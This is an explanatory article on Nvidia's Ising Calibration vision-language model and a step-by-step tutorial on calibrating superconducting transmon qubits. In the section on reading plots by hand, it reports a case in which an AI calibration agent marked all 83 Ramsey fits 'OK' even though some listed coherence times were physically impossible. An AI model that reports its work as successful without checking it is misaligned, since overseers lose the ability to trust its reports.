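# Nvidia Ising Calibration: a vision-language model for tuning quantum processors

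## What Nvidia released and what it is for

Ising Calibration is an AI model from the chipmaker Nvidia that reads the graphs physicists produce while they tune a quantum computer. Given a graph and a question about it, the model describes the graph, assesses whether the experiment worked, and suggests what to do next. Nvidia released the first version on 14 April 2026 and an update, version 1.5, that July. A physicist can use it as an assistant, or a laboratory can build it into a program that runs the tuning with little human help. The software is named after the Ising model, a simplified mathematical description of magnetism, which plays no part in how it works.

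### Qubits, gates and gate errors

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits. A qubit is a physical system with two usable states, labelled 0 and 1, that can also be in a combination of the two:

$$|\psi\rangle = \alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$$

A measurement gives 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$, and the two probabilities sum to 1. Many physical systems can serve as a qubit, including a small superconducting circuit cooled close to absolute zero, a single atom trapped by laser light, and the spin of an electron. The device that holds the qubits is the quantum processor, or QPU, and conventional electronics drive it from outside.

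A gate is one elementary operation on one or two qubits. On a superconducting processor, it is usually a microwave pulse sent to the qubit. The word comes from ordinary chips, where a logic gate is a fixed piece of circuitry. The pulse's frequency, strength and duration determine what it does. A pulse of the right strength turns 0 into 1, but a slightly stronger one overshoots and leaves the qubit in a combination of the two that occasionally still measures as 0. The gate error is the probability that an operation goes wrong in this or any other way.

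The tolerances are tight. If the pulse that should flip a qubit from 0 to 1 is too strong by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the chance of finding the qubit still in 0 is $\sin^2(\pi\varepsilon/2)$, or about one in a thousand for a 2% excess. This error from a single setting roughly equals the total error rate that Nvidia's launch post gives for the best processors, one error per thousand operations. Repeated pulses compound the error because each overshoots in the same direction. After ten pulses the chance of a wrong result is nearly 10%, whereas ten unrelated errors of that size would give 1%.

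Even at one error per thousand operations, a calculation of a thousand operations would have only about a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake. Nvidia says useful scientific and commercial work requires one error in a trillion operations or better. Tuning can lower the error rate only as far as the hardware allows, so reaching that level also requires error correction, a separate technique that runs during the computation.

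### Drift, bring-up and retuning

Calibration means measuring a processor's properties and setting its control parameters so that the gates work as intended. No two manufactured superconducting circuits are exactly alike, so each qubit responds at its own frequency and needs its own pulses. Qubits made from identical atoms also need individual settings, because the traps and laser beams around them differ. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the paper that accompanied the first release, lists the main parameters to set: the frequencies at which qubits change state, pulse amplitudes, readout settings, trapping conditions, and the couplings between qubits.

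Each qubit reportedly needs dozens of experiments, and the result of one can invalidate another. For instance, if an engineer corrects the frequency of a pulse, the strength found at the old frequency may no longer be right. Calibrating a full processor with a few hundred qubits therefore produces thousands of plots, some of them from repeated experiments.

The values also change because of drift, which is the change over time in a qubit's properties or in the equipment that controls it. Cao and colleagues attribute drift to fluctuations in the environment and instabilities in the hardware. For example, a microscopic defect in the material of a superconducting chip can shift a nearby qubit's frequency, and a change in room temperature can alter an amplifier's output. A pulse that was correct in the morning may therefore be slightly wrong by evening, even if nobody has changed it.

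This leaves laboratories with two different jobs, bring-up and retuning. Bring-up is the first full calibration of a new or newly cooled processor, and doing it slowly delays the machine's first use. The engineer starts from design values that may be well off, scans wide ranges, and gets many plots that show no signal. Retuning repeats part of the calibration because parameters have drifted. It starts from settings that recently worked, so the scans can be narrow, and the main problem is finding which values have changed. When retuning is slow, users repeatedly lose access to a working machine while they wait for it to finish.

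On its Ising product page, Nvidia lists both jobs as uses for the model. In the press release, Nvidia (2026) promises to reduce calibration time "from days to hours" but doesn't distinguish between the two jobs.

### A model that reads plots and writes text

Nearly all of these experiments produce a plot that somebody has to look at. Software can fit a curve to the data and extract a number, but if the data do not have the shape the curve assumes, the fit may return a wrong number. An experienced physicist often spots this at a glance. Ising Calibration is an attempt to automate that visual check.

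Ising Calibration is a vision-language model. A language model is a neural network that, after training on very large amounts of text, produces new text a fragment at a time. A vision-language model also has a component that converts images into numbers the same network can process, so a user can ask about a picture and get a written answer. Nvidia further trained general-purpose models of this kind on calibration plots. The input can be informal. A sample request from Nvidia pairs an image of a resonator spectroscopy scan, which measures how a superconducting chip responds across a range of frequencies, with a couple of sentences about the experiment and some questions in everyday English.

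Cao and colleagues describe vision-language models as the "eyes" of a calibration agent, a program in which an AI model chooses steps, calls tools such as measurement software, and acts on the results. The comparison is a good one because Ising Calibration reads plots and returns text, but sends no pulses and changes no settings. Nvidia (2026) states on the download page for the packaged form of version 1.5 that the package does not support tool calling, the mechanism by which a language model issues structured requests for other software to carry out. A person or a separate program has to decide what to do with the model's answer and operate the instruments.

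Nvidia's descriptions of the model differ in how much autonomy they suggest. The title of its July announcement includes the phrase "Fully Automated Quantum Computer Calibration". On the model card, the technical data sheet for the same version, Nvidia (2026) advises that experts in the field should validate the outputs before anyone acts on them. Nvidia's *Ising-Calibration-1-35B-A3B*, the page for the packaged first version, gave the purpose as only "research and demonstration". The cautious statements are the better guide to the model. Full automation, where a laboratory achieves it, depends on the whole system around the model, including the checks built into that system.

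### The two versions and their licences

The weights, or parameters, of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further, because its developer publishes the weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private and customers send their data to the developer's servers. Being able to run a model on their own machines matters to companies that build quantum processors, because calibration plots reveal a good deal about how a design performs. Nvidia promotes the model partly on the basis that this data can stay on site.

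Nvidia also calls the model "open source". Cao and colleagues, most of whom work at partner institutions, call the first version "open-weight", which is the safer term. Open-source software comes with what a programmer needs to rebuild it, and for an AI model that would include the training data. The landing page that Nvidia set up for the Ising family in April listed only one dataset, QCalEval, a collection of plots and questions for testing models. Usage is loose, however. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, many people call any model that users can host themselves "open weight".

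The details below come from two Nvidia model cards, *ising-calibration-1-35b-a3b* (2026) and *Ising Calibration 1.5 31B BF16*. The July dates come from the hosted version's card and Nvidia's *Ising* list of posts. Hugging Face is a public website for sharing AI models.

| | Ising Calibration 1 | Ising Calibration 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 April 2026 | hosted preview dated 20 July 2026, announcement 27 July 2026 |
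| Parameters | about 35 billion, with about 3 billion active at a time | about 31 billion, all active |
| Base model | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Gemma 4 31B |
| Licence | NVIDIA Open Model License | OpenMDW 1.1 |
| Weights | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Hosted access | NVIDIA Build | NVIDIA Build |

Version 1 is a mixture of experts, a model with 256 sub-networks that uses only 8 of them for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Version 1.5 is dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token. It needs about 11% less memory than version 1 at the same numerical precision, a saving Nvidia advertises, but roughly ten times as much arithmetic per token. Nvidia also published a compressed version of 1.5 that stores the weights at lower precision and fits on a single graphics processor or on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI work. Nvidia reports that the compressed version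 is slightly less accurate.

Nvidia changed the licence between April and July after a change in company policy. Version 1 is covered by Nvidia's Open Model License, which permits commercial use and lets users own any modified models they make. However, a user who disables a safety guardrail without replacing it with a similar one loses all rights to the model. Users must also comply with Nvidia's separate ethics terms, and Nvidia may update the agreement to meet legal requirements. On 28 May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced that Nvidia would release future Ising models under OpenMDW 1.1, a licence written for AI models.

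The short OpenMDW licence lets anyone "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", provided that they include the licence text and copyright notices when they pass the materials on. A user who sues someone, claiming that the model infringes patents or copyrights, loses these rights unless that user was sued first. In August, Dolan submitted the licence on behalf of the Linux Foundation to the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences. The submission, *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), gives Ising Calibration 1.5 as one example of the licence's use. Nvidia's ordinary software licence covers the ready-to-run package for version 1.5, but a laboratory that wants only the permissive terms can download the bare weights and run them with open-source software such as vLLM.

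### Ising Decoding is a separate product

The same family includes Ising Decoding, a separate set of models for quantum error correction. The "2.5 times faster, 3 times more accurate" figures in much of the press refer to those models, not to calibration. Campus Technology's *Nvidia Unveils 'Ising' Quantum AI Model* (2026) correctly attributes the figures to decoding but mentions automated calibration in the same sentence, so a quick reader could apply them to both products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia releases Ising open AI models* keeps the two tasks separate.

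Error correction spreads the information of one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly measures some of them to detect errors. A decoder uses those measurements to work out which errors have probably occurred. Nvidia offers two small networks that do part of the decoding before PyMatching, a widely used open-source decoder, does the rest. The two headline figures come from different networks and different tests. The factor of 2.5 compares the speed of the faster network plus PyMatching with that of PyMatching alone. The factor of 3 is the accuracy gain from the more accurate network, tested on a larger error-correcting code. On the smaller code, where Nvidia reports speed and accuracy for both networks, the faster one improves accuracy by a factor of only 1.11 and the more accurate one by 1.53.

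The decoding networks have about 0.9 million and 1.8 million parameters, compared with 31 billion for Ising Calibration 1.5. They have to be small because decoding must keep up with errors as they arise. Nvidia reports 2.33 microseconds per round of measurements for the accurate network with PyMatching. Calibration allows enough time for a larger model to generate a written response. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) names IQM Quantum Computers as a company that calibrates its processors with Ising, and SEEQC as one that is building Ising into its hardware for real-time error correction.

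## Calibrating a superconducting qubit, measurement by measurement

The transmon, the most widely used superconducting qubit, is a small electrical circuit with a series of energy levels. In a circuit made of a coil and a capacitor, the levels are evenly spaced, so a pulse that lifts the circuit from level 0 to level 1 also lifts it from 1 to 2 and beyond. *A Quantum Engineer's Guide to Superconducting Qubits* (Krantz, Kjaergaard and colleagues, 2019) explains that replacing the coil with a Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a thin insulating barrier, makes the spacing uneven. The step from 0 to 1 then has its own frequency, typically between 4 and 8 GHz. The step from 1 to 2 is 200 to 300 MHz lower, a difference called the anharmonicity.

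In a frequency-tunable transmon, two junctions form a loop. A current in a nearby wire, the flux line, sends magnetic flux through the loop and changes the qubit's frequency. A second wire, the drive line, carries the microwave pulses that act as gates. The qubit sits next to a resonator, a strip of superconducting metal that resonates at a microwave frequency. The resonator's frequency shifts slightly with the qubit's state, so the electronics read the qubit by probing the resonator.

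Gao, Rol and colleagues (2021), in *A practical guide for building superconducting quantum devices*, draw the calibration of one such qubit as a graph, with arrows from each experiment to those that need its result. Souza, Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Characterizing Transmon Qubits*, follow much the same sequence on a commercial five-qubit chip. The order can vary. In *Superstrong Dynamics and Directional Emission of a Giant Atom* (2025), for example, the Ramsey measurement comes before the final setting of the pulse strength. But some steps must follow others because they use a number that only the earlier step can supply.

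### Resonator spectroscopy

The physicist first finds the resonator by sending a microwave tone down the readout line, sweeping its frequency, and recording how much gets through. A good plot is flat except for one narrow dip for each resonator on the line, though some wiring layouts give a peak instead. The centre of the dip is the readout frequency. The dip's width measures how quickly the resonator loses energy, which limits the readout speed.

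A second sweep varies the power as well. Souza and colleagues start with a strong tone, about ten trillionths of a watt at the resonator. At that power the qubit has effectively no influence, and the dip sits at the resonator's own "bare" frequency. As the power falls, the qubit shifts the dip to a "dressed" frequency, which shows that a working qubit is attached. Every later step reads the qubit at or near the dressed frequency, with a power low enough to keep the dip there.

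The most common bad plot is a flat line, often because the scan missed the resonator. On the 112-qubit chip that Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tuned with an AI agent in *Vibe Calibration*, the resonators are near 7.0 GHz and only about 2 MHz wide, so a sweep in 5 MHz steps can skip one. The remedy is to scan a wider range in finer steps. If a careful wide scan still finds nothing, the fault is probably in a cable or an amplifier.

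Gao and colleagues show an extra, weaker line beside the expected one, caused by leftover heat in the qubit. The heat puts the qubit in state 1 part of the time, which gives the resonator a second frequency.

### Qubit spectroscopy, and the map against flux

The physicist holds a readout tone at the resonator's dressed frequency and sweeps the frequency of a second tone on the drive line. When the second tone matches the qubit's 0-to-1 frequency, $f_{01}$, the qubit absorbs energy, the resonator's frequency shifts, and the readout signal changes. A good plot has a level background and a single clear peak, whose centre is the first estimate of $f_{01}$ and the starting point for all the control pulses.

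The right drive power is hard to choose because nobody knows in advance how strongly the drive line couples to the qubit. Too little power produces no peak, while too much broadens the peak until it merges with the background. Souza and colleagues measured one qubit with three pulses of decreasing power and got peak widths of 43, 23 and 15 MHz. The practical solution is to repeat the scan at several powers. Even a clean peak may be slightly displaced, because a readout tone that stays on during the scan shifts the qubit's frequency. Sending the readout pulse after the drive pulse removes that shift.

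A strong drive can also produce a false peak. Two photons together can lift the transmon from 0 to 2 when each supplies half the energy, which happens at a drive frequency of $f_{01}$ plus half the anharmonicity. With an anharmonicity of −200 MHz, the false peak lies 100 MHz below the true one and can look just as convincing. Lowering the power helps because the two-photon peak fades faster. Once the physicist knows which peak is which, they can calculate the anharmonicity from the distance between the two.

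For a tunable qubit, the next step is to repeat the scan at a series of flux-line currents, which produces a two-dimensional map where the qubit appears as an arch. At the top of the arch, the "sweet spot", a small change in flux hardly alters the qubit's frequency, so magnetic noise does the least harm. Gao and colleagues suggest first finding this point roughly by tracking the resonator, whose frequency also varies with flux and peaks at the sweet spot when the qubit's frequency is below the resonator's. The map is worth making because missing the sweet spot can shorten the coherence time, which is obtained from the Ramsey measurement described below. On the same chip, Xu and colleagues found a median coherence time of 14.4 microseconds when an expert tuned each qubit to its sweet spot and 7.9 microseconds when an agent only came close.

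A line that stays flat across the map means the flux current is not reaching the qubit, or the peak did not come from the qubit. The physicist checks the wiring, then looks for a different peak. Several parallel arches usually mean neighbouring qubits or two-photon transitions also appear in the map. In that case, Xu and colleagues take the highest of the near-parallel arches as the true one.

At this stage, Google's engineers instead hold the drive tone at the frequency they want and sweep the flux until the qubit's frequency matches it, as described in the *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019).

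### Rabi oscillation

Now the physicist knows roughly where the qubit is and can start to control it. The Rabi experiment applies one pulse at $f_{01}$, reads the qubit, and repeats with longer and longer pulses. The qubit swings from 0 to 1 and back:

$$P_1(t) = \frac{\Omega^2}{\Omega^2+\delta^2}\,\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\Omega^2+\delta^2}\;t}{2}\right)$$

Here $P_1$ is the probability of finding the qubit in state 1, $t$ is the pulse length, and $\Omega$ is the Rabi frequency in radians per second, which is proportional to the pulse strength. The detuning $\delta$ is the difference between the drive frequency and $f_{01}$, multiplied by $2\pi$ to convert it to radians per second.

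A good plot shows a regular wave that starts at the level for 0 and covers at least one full oscillation. With no detuning, the first maximum comes at $t = \pi/\Omega$, and a pulse of that length is a π pulse, which turns 0 into 1. If the qubit completes 25 oscillations per microsecond, the π pulse lasts 20 nanoseconds. Most laboratories then fix the pulse length and sweep its strength. This gives the same kind of wave and sets the π pulse's amplitude. Single-shot readout, T1 and Ramsey all need that pulse or half of it.

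Each point on the plot is an average of repeated measurements. *Introduction to Experimental Quantum Measurement with Superconducting Qubits* (2019) suggests about 200 repetitions per point, which leaves a statistical error of up to 3.5 percentage points, small enough to see a wave but too large for fine tuning.

Repeating the sweep at a range of drive frequencies gives the chevron, a pattern of nested V-shaped stripes. As *A Practical Introduction to Benchmarking and Characterization of Quantum Computers* (2024) explains, the oscillation is slowest and largest exactly on resonance, so the centre of the pattern marks $f_{01}$. This estimate is rough because a small frequency error barely changes the oscillation rate. If the rate is 25 oscillations per microsecond on resonance, the formula gives 25.02 for a drive that is off by 1 MHz, a change of less than a tenth of a percent. The qubit therefore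 needs a separate frequency measurement later.

When the plot is flat, the drive is usually at the wrong frequency or too weak, so the physicist returns to spectroscopy or turns up the power. An oscillation that is too fast for the spacing of the points is more dangerous, because the plot can look perfect. Suppose the qubit oscillates 40 times per microsecond and the scan takes a point every 20 nanoseconds. The points then fall exactly on a curve that oscillates 10 times per microsecond. A fit would put the π pulse at 50 nanoseconds, but in that time the real qubit completes two oscillations and returns to 0. Shorter steps or a weaker pulse fix this. Xu and colleagues ask for at least ten points per oscillation.

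The Rabi plot also reveals the false peak from spectroscopy. Doubling the pulse strength makes a genuine 0-to-1 swing twice as fast, but a two-photon swing roughly four times as fast. In Xu and colleagues' procedure, a wrong ratio means going back to spectroscopy.

### Single-shot readout

So far the physicist has averaged many repetitions, but a quantum computer has to determine from a single measurement whether a qubit is 0 or 1. To set this up, the physicist prepares the qubit in 0 a few thousand times, then equally often in 1, using a π pulse, and plots each result as a dot. The dot's coordinates, I and Q, together give the strength and phase of the signal that returned from the resonator.

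In a good plot, the dots form two round clouds with clear space between them. A dividing line through the gap becomes the threshold for all later measurements. The usual score is the readout fidelity,

$$F = 1 - \frac{P(0\,|\,1) + P(1\,|\,0)}{2}$$

where $P(0\,|\,1)$ is the probability of reading 0 after preparing 1, and $P(1\,|\,0)$ is the reverse. If 2% of the zeros and 6% of the ones come out wrong, the fidelity is 96%.

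The physicist sweeps the readout frequency, power and duration to separate the clouds. Now that a π pulse can put the qubit in 1, they can measure the resonator with the qubit in either state and choose the frequency at which the two responses differ most. Longer and stronger readout tightens the clouds, but a longer readout gives the qubit more time to fall from 1 to 0, and a strong tone can knock it out of its state. Readout remains a weak point on real machines. *Technology and Performance Benchmarks of IQM's 20-Qubit Quantum Computer* (Abdurakhimov, Adam and colleagues, 2024) reports a median readout error of 3% on IQM's Garnet processor, against 0.09% for single-qubit gates.

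Overlapping clouds usually call for another sweep of the readout settings. A different failure can look healthy. In an example from Cao and colleagues' QCalEval, the plots for 0 and 1 both show two clouds, with dots split between them in almost the same proportions, 80/20 in one plot and 76/24 in the other. The readout may need work too, but the main fault is that the π pulse isn't exciting the qubit. Tuning the readout won't fix that, so the physicist has to go back to the Rabi measurement.

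### T1 relaxation

A qubit in state 1 eventually loses its energy and drops to 0. To time this, the physicist applies a π pulse, waits, and reads the qubit, sweeping the waiting time $t$. The signal follows

$$S(t) = A\,e^{-t/T_1} + B$$

where $S$ is the measured signal, $A$ is the height of the drop, $B$ is the level at which it settles, and $T_1$ is the relaxation time, after which 37% of the drop is still to come. A good plot is a smooth curve that starts high, bends, and flattens out well before the scan ends.

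No pulse setting comes directly from $T_1$, but $T_1$ limits both the coherence time and the length of a useful readout. It also determines how long to wait between repetitions if the qubit is to settle back to 0 by itself.

The classic mistake is to scan too short a range of delays. Xu and colleagues found a median $T_1$ of about 96 microseconds in both the expert's and the agent's measurements. If a scan of such a qubit stopped at 20 microseconds, the signal would fall by only 19%. That part of the curve is nearly straight, so very different combinations of $A$, $B$ and $T_1$ can fit it. Extending the scan to several times the expected $T_1$ solves this. A completely flat plot usually means that the π pulse has failed. $T_1$ also varies over time on a real chip, so a single good plot shows only its value at the time of measurement.

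### Ramsey fringes

The Ramsey experiment measures the qubit's frequency far more precisely than spectroscopy can. It uses a π/2 pulse, half of a π pulse, which puts the qubit into an equal combination of 0 and 1. The combination has a phase, something like the position of a clock hand. If the drive and the qubit have slightly different frequencies, the hand turns during the wait that follows. A second π/2 pulse converts its position into a probability of measuring 1. Sweeping the wait $t$ produces a fading wave, the Ramsey fringe:

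$$S(t) = A\,e^{-(t/T_2^*)^n}\cos(2\pi f t + \varphi) + B$$

$S$ is again the signal, $A$ is the fringe's initial amplitude, $B$ is its centre line, and $\varphi$ is its starting phase. The fringe frequency $f$ is the difference between the drive and qubit frequencies. $T_2^*$ is the coherence time, over which the fringe fades. The exponent $n$ describes the shape of the fading, and is close to 1 for an ordinary exponential and larger when the qubit's frequency drifts slowly during the measurement.

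If the drive were nearly perfect, the fringe would be so slow that the fading would hide it. Physicists therefore add a deliberate detuning, either by shifting the microwave source or by advancing the phase of the second pulse in step with the wait. If the deliberate detuning is 1.00 MHz and the fringe comes out at 1.12 MHz, the drive is off by either 0.12 MHz or 2.12 MHz in the opposite direction, because a cosine is the same for positive and negative frequencies. A second run with the detuning at −1.00 MHz distinguishes the two. An error of +0.12 MHz gives a fringe at 0.88 MHz, while an error of −2.12 MHz gives one at 3.12 MHz. *A Practical Introduction to Benchmarking and Characterization of Quantum Computers* shows fringes at four deliberate detunings, −2, −1, 1 and 2 MHz. Repeating the original measurement after the correction can catch a mix-up of signs in the software. The fringe should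 now be at 1.00 MHz. If it is at 1.24 MHz, the engineer has moved the drive the wrong way.

An error of 0.1 MHz may sound negligible beside a qubit frequency of 4 or 5 GHz. Yet a frequency error of 100 kHz turns the phase by

$$2\pi \times 100{,}000\ \text{Hz} \times 0.000001\ \text{s} = 0.63\ \text{radians}$$

in one microsecond, or 36 degrees. Within a single 20-nanosecond gate it hardly matters. But a qubit that waits a full microsecond while its neighbours work picks up an average error of about 6%. Errors of this size arise by themselves. Xu and colleagues saw the frequencies on their chip drift by a median of 85 kHz over 72 hours.

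A good Ramsey plot shows several clear oscillations whose amplitude shrinks smoothly. If there are too few, the fit can't reliably separate oscillation from decay, and the physicist should lengthen the scan or increase the deliberate detuning. Too many oscillations leave too few points to trace each one. Gao and colleagues recommend starting with a short scan, which works even when errors are large, and then lengthening it in stages to make the estimate more precise.

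The most troublesome case is beating, in which the fringe fades, recovers and fades again. This happens when the signal contains two nearby frequencies, often because the qubit jumped between them during the scan. A single-cosine fit will still return a frequency and a $T_2^*$, but neither is reliable. The physicist can repeat the scan to see whether the second frequency persists, and if it does, fit two frequencies or move the qubit to a different operating point.

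An additional π pulse halfway through the wait cancels the effect of slow frequency drift. If the signal then lasts much longer, slow drift was causing much of the decay.

### DRAG and the fine tuning of pulses

A short pulse contains a spread of frequencies, and some of them can reach the step from 1 to 2 and push the qubit out of its two working states. Slower pulses would avoid this but would give the qubit more time to decay. The usual compromise is a smooth pulse of about 20 nanoseconds with a correction called DRAG (derivative removal by adiabatic gate). The pulse has two parts, a quarter of a wave apart:

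$$I(t) = G\,e^{-(t-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad Q(t) = -D\,\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\,I(t)$$

The main part $I$ is a bell curve with height $G$, centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$, which is typically 4 to 6 nanoseconds. The correction $Q$ is proportional to the slope of the bell curve, and $D$ sets the size of the correction. $G$ is already known from the Rabi experiment, which is usually run with $D$ at zero.

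To find $D$, the physicist runs two short sequences that should give the same result, and sweeps $D$ for both. In one, a π pulse about the y axis comes before a π/2 pulse about the x axis, and in the other the axes are swapped. (The phase of the microwaves sets the axis about which a pulse turns the qubit's state.) A good plot shows two sloping lines that cross near the middle of the range, and the crossing gives $D$. If they cross at the edge, the physicist needs to shift the range. If the points are just scatter, the qubit is probably not responding properly, and the fitted lines mean nothing. Two almost flat lines fitted to noise will still cross somewhere, so a script that checks only for a crossing will still return a value for $D$.

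The Ramsey measurement has to come first because its result doesn't depend on $D$. A wrong frequency and a wrong $D$ have similar effects on many pulse tests, but once the frequency is right, the physicist can attribute any remaining error to the pulse shape.

The strength of the pulse gets its final adjustment last. For a π pulse that turns the qubit 1% too far, the excess angle is $\theta = 0.01\pi$, or 0.031 radians, and the average gate error is

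$$\epsilon = \frac{1-\cos\theta}{3} \approx \frac{\theta^2}{6} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-4}$$

or about 1.6 in 10,000. The average runs over all possible starting states. It is lower than the 2.5 in 10,000 for a qubit that starts in 0, because states along the axis of rotation don't notice the excess. Next to the median single-qubit error of 9 in 10,000 on Garnet, a 1% excess is tolerable but no longer trivial.

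A 1% error in pulse strength is hard to see in a plot of one Rabi wave, so physicists amplify it by repeating the pulse. They apply a π/2 pulse and then an even number of π pulses. If the strength is right, the qubit has a 50% chance of being in 1 however many π pulses they apply, and the plotted points stay level. If each π pulse is 1% too strong, 20 of them raise that chance to 79%. A steady climb or fall in the plot means the strength needs correcting.

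The AllXY test checks several settings at once. It runs 21 pairs of pulses whose results should form a staircase, with five points at 0, twelve at 0.5 and four at 1. Different faults distort the steps in different ways, and Gao and colleagues note that a trained experimenter can recognise these patterns quickly. *Entanglement and Quantum Error Correction with Superconducting Qubits* (2013) treats Rabi and Ramsey measurements as coarse adjustments and AllXY as a more sensitive check.

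### Two-qubit gates

A computer also needs gates that make two qubits interact. Gao and colleagues describe three approaches. Fast flux pulses take under 50 nanoseconds but pull a qubit away from its sweet spot, while gates that use only microwaves take roughly 150 to 500 nanoseconds and need no fast flux control. The third approach uses an oscillating flux and is slower than fast flux pulses. Garnet uses a variant of the first approach. A tunable coupler, itself a transmon, sits between each pair of neighbouring qubits, and a flux pulse on the coupler switches the interaction on for 20 to 40 nanoseconds.

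First the physicist maps the coupler's frequency against its flux, much as for a qubit. A good map shows bright curves that bend away from each other where the coupler and qubit frequencies would otherwise cross. The physicist uses the map to find the flux setting that turns the interaction off. To test that setting, the physicist measures a Ramsey fringe on one qubit twice, with the neighbour in 0 and then in 1. The two fringes should have the same frequency. Any difference comes from leftover interaction, which would corrupt the qubits even while they are idle.

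The usual gate is the controlled-Z, or CZ, which reverses the sign of the state in which both qubits are 1 and leaves the other three states unchanged. To set it up, the physicist starts both qubits in 1 and sweeps the height and length of the flux pulse. During the pulse, the pair moves into a state in which one qubit is at level 2 and then returns, which produces another chevron. The pulse should last exactly one round trip at the centre of the pattern, which is why the earlier steps had to measure the qubit frequencies and the anharmonicity. A lopsided chevron often means the cable is distorting the flux pulse, and the engineer then shapes the pulse in advance to compensate.

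The last check measures a pair of Ramsey-style fringes with the gate included. This time they should be 180 degrees apart. Being off by 10 degrees can add about 5 errors per 1,000 gates, as much as the entire median CZ error on Garnet.

### Reading a plot by hand

An experienced physicist checks the shape of the curve before the fitted numbers. For the 1.12 MHz Ramsey fringe, a 10-microsecond scan should show about eleven oscillations that steadily shrink. If the oscillations grow again, or if there are only two, the physicist looks into the cause before using the fit.

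The next step is to check the fit. The curve should pass through the points, the leftover differences should be random rather than form a wave of their own, and the uncertainty should be small. The result must also be physically possible. $T_2^*$ can never exceed twice $T_1$, because losing energy also destroys the phase. Xu and colleagues publish the log of one run in which the agent's summary marks all 83 Ramsey fits in three groups of qubits as "OK" and lists median coherence times from about 19 to 3,433 microseconds. The median $T_1$ in that run was about 70 microseconds, so a physicist who knows the rule would immediately reject the upper figure, however well the curve matched the points.

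Then the physicist decides whether to accept the value, scan again or go back to an earlier step. The precision required depends on how the value will be used. An uncertainty of 1 MHz is acceptable after spectroscopy, because the Ramsey measurement will refine the value, but it is too large after Ramsey. Sometimes the physicist can fix the problem without touching the hardware. Cao and colleagues show a coupler map with clean, bright curves and a fitted line that misses them. The measurement worked, so the physicist only needs to redo the fit with better starting values.

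### How one wrong value spoils the rest

Suppose the physicist mistakes the two-photon peak, 100 MHz below the real $f_{01}$, for $f_{01}$ itself. A strong pulse at that frequency produces an oscillation, and the fit may be excellent, but the resulting "π pulse" moves the qubit from 0 to 2. State 2 also shifts the resonator, so the single-shot plot still has two clouds, but the threshold now separates 0 from 2. The T1 scan shows a plausible decay, but it is the decay of level 2 by way of level 1. Each plot may look fine on its own, even though most of the values are useless.

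Smaller errors also affect later measurements. If the flux setting is slightly off, the qubit's and resonator's frequencies are wrong, which blurs the readout clouds. If the π pulse is weak, some of the shots labelled 1 are really 0, and the readout looks worse than it is. A physicist who responds by raising the readout power may disturb the qubit and shorten its apparent $T_1$. The symptom often appears two or three steps after the cause. After correcting an early value, the physicist has to repeat every step that depended on it.

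### More qubits and more couplers

Each additional qubit requires the full chain of measurements, and the couplers require their own. Garnet's 20 qubits need 30 couplers, for a total of 50 tunable transmons and 76 control lines. On a large square grid, the number of couplers approaches two per qubit. Every coupler needs a flux map, a setting that turns the coupling off, and a tuned gate, and each gate depends on good values for both of its qubits.

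A qubit can also disrupt a gate between two others. When a flux pulse shifts one qubit's frequency toward its partner's, that frequency may cross a third qubit's, and the engineer then has to shift the third qubit away for the duration of the gate. Gao and colleagues warn that tracking such collisions can quickly become intractable on a large device. Retuning one qubit may therefore mean revisiting the gates around it.

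Measuring many qubits at once saves time. Xu and colleagues divided the qubits on their chip into four groups of 28, each of which the electronics could safely handle at once. But pulses meant for one qubit leak to others, so a value measured while nearby qubits are idle may not hold when they are in use. On Garnet, running CZ gates on more closely spaced pairs at the same time lowered their average fidelity by 0.6 percentage points. Measuring one qubit after another avoids this leakage but gives the parameters time to drift. Gao and colleagues point out that a full sequential calibration of a large processor can take about as long as the parameters take to change, so the first qubits may need retuning by the time the last ones are ready.

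## Automating calibration with scripts and optimisers

Laboratories were using software to automate much of the calibration work long before language models existed, and they still rely on it. A script runs an experiment, fits a curve and updates a pulse setting. Larger programs choose which experiment to run next, and optimisers tune thousands of settings together.

### A scripted measurement, from sweep to stored value

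In the Rabi measurement that sets the strength of the π pulse, for example, the script loads the qubit's current frequency and readout settings, then sends pulses of, say, 51 different strengths, 1,000 times each. For each strength $x_i$ it calculates the fraction of 1s, $y_i$, and an error bar $\sigma_i = \sqrt{y_i(1-y_i)/1000}$, which is at most 1.6 percentage points.

Next the script fits the curve that its programmer assumed, here a cosine $f(x)$ with an unknown height, period and centre line. The fitting software adjusts these parameters to minimise

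$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{y_i - f(x_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

The search starts from an initial guess and improves it step by step, so a poor guess can leave the search stuck at the wrong period. *Curve Analysis*, part of the documentation for IBM's open-source package Qiskit Experiments, warns that fits without initial guesses often turn out badly. Programmers therefore write a rule that estimates the starting values from the data, and set limits on each parameter. The software can also try several starting points and keep the best fit.

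The script then has to decide whether to trust the result. Two common scores are

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - f(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}, \qquad \chi^2_{\text{red}} = \frac{\chi^2}{N-p}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average of the data, $N$ the number of points and $p$ the number of fitted parameters. R-squared is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, with 1 as a perfect score. Reduced chi-squared compares the misses with the error bars, and comes out near 1 if the curve and the error bars are both right.

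The thresholds are rules of thumb. Qiskit labels a fit "good" if the reduced chi-squared is below 3, which allows the curve to miss the points by about 1.7 error bars on average. By default, *stanza.analysis.criterion*, a function in Conductor Quantum's control software, accepts a fit if R-squared is at least 0.7 and the typical miss is no more than 20% of the data's range. A curve that leaves 30% of the variation unexplained can pass. Some scripts use the signal-to-noise ratio instead and require a peak to be, for example, five times higher than the scatter around it.

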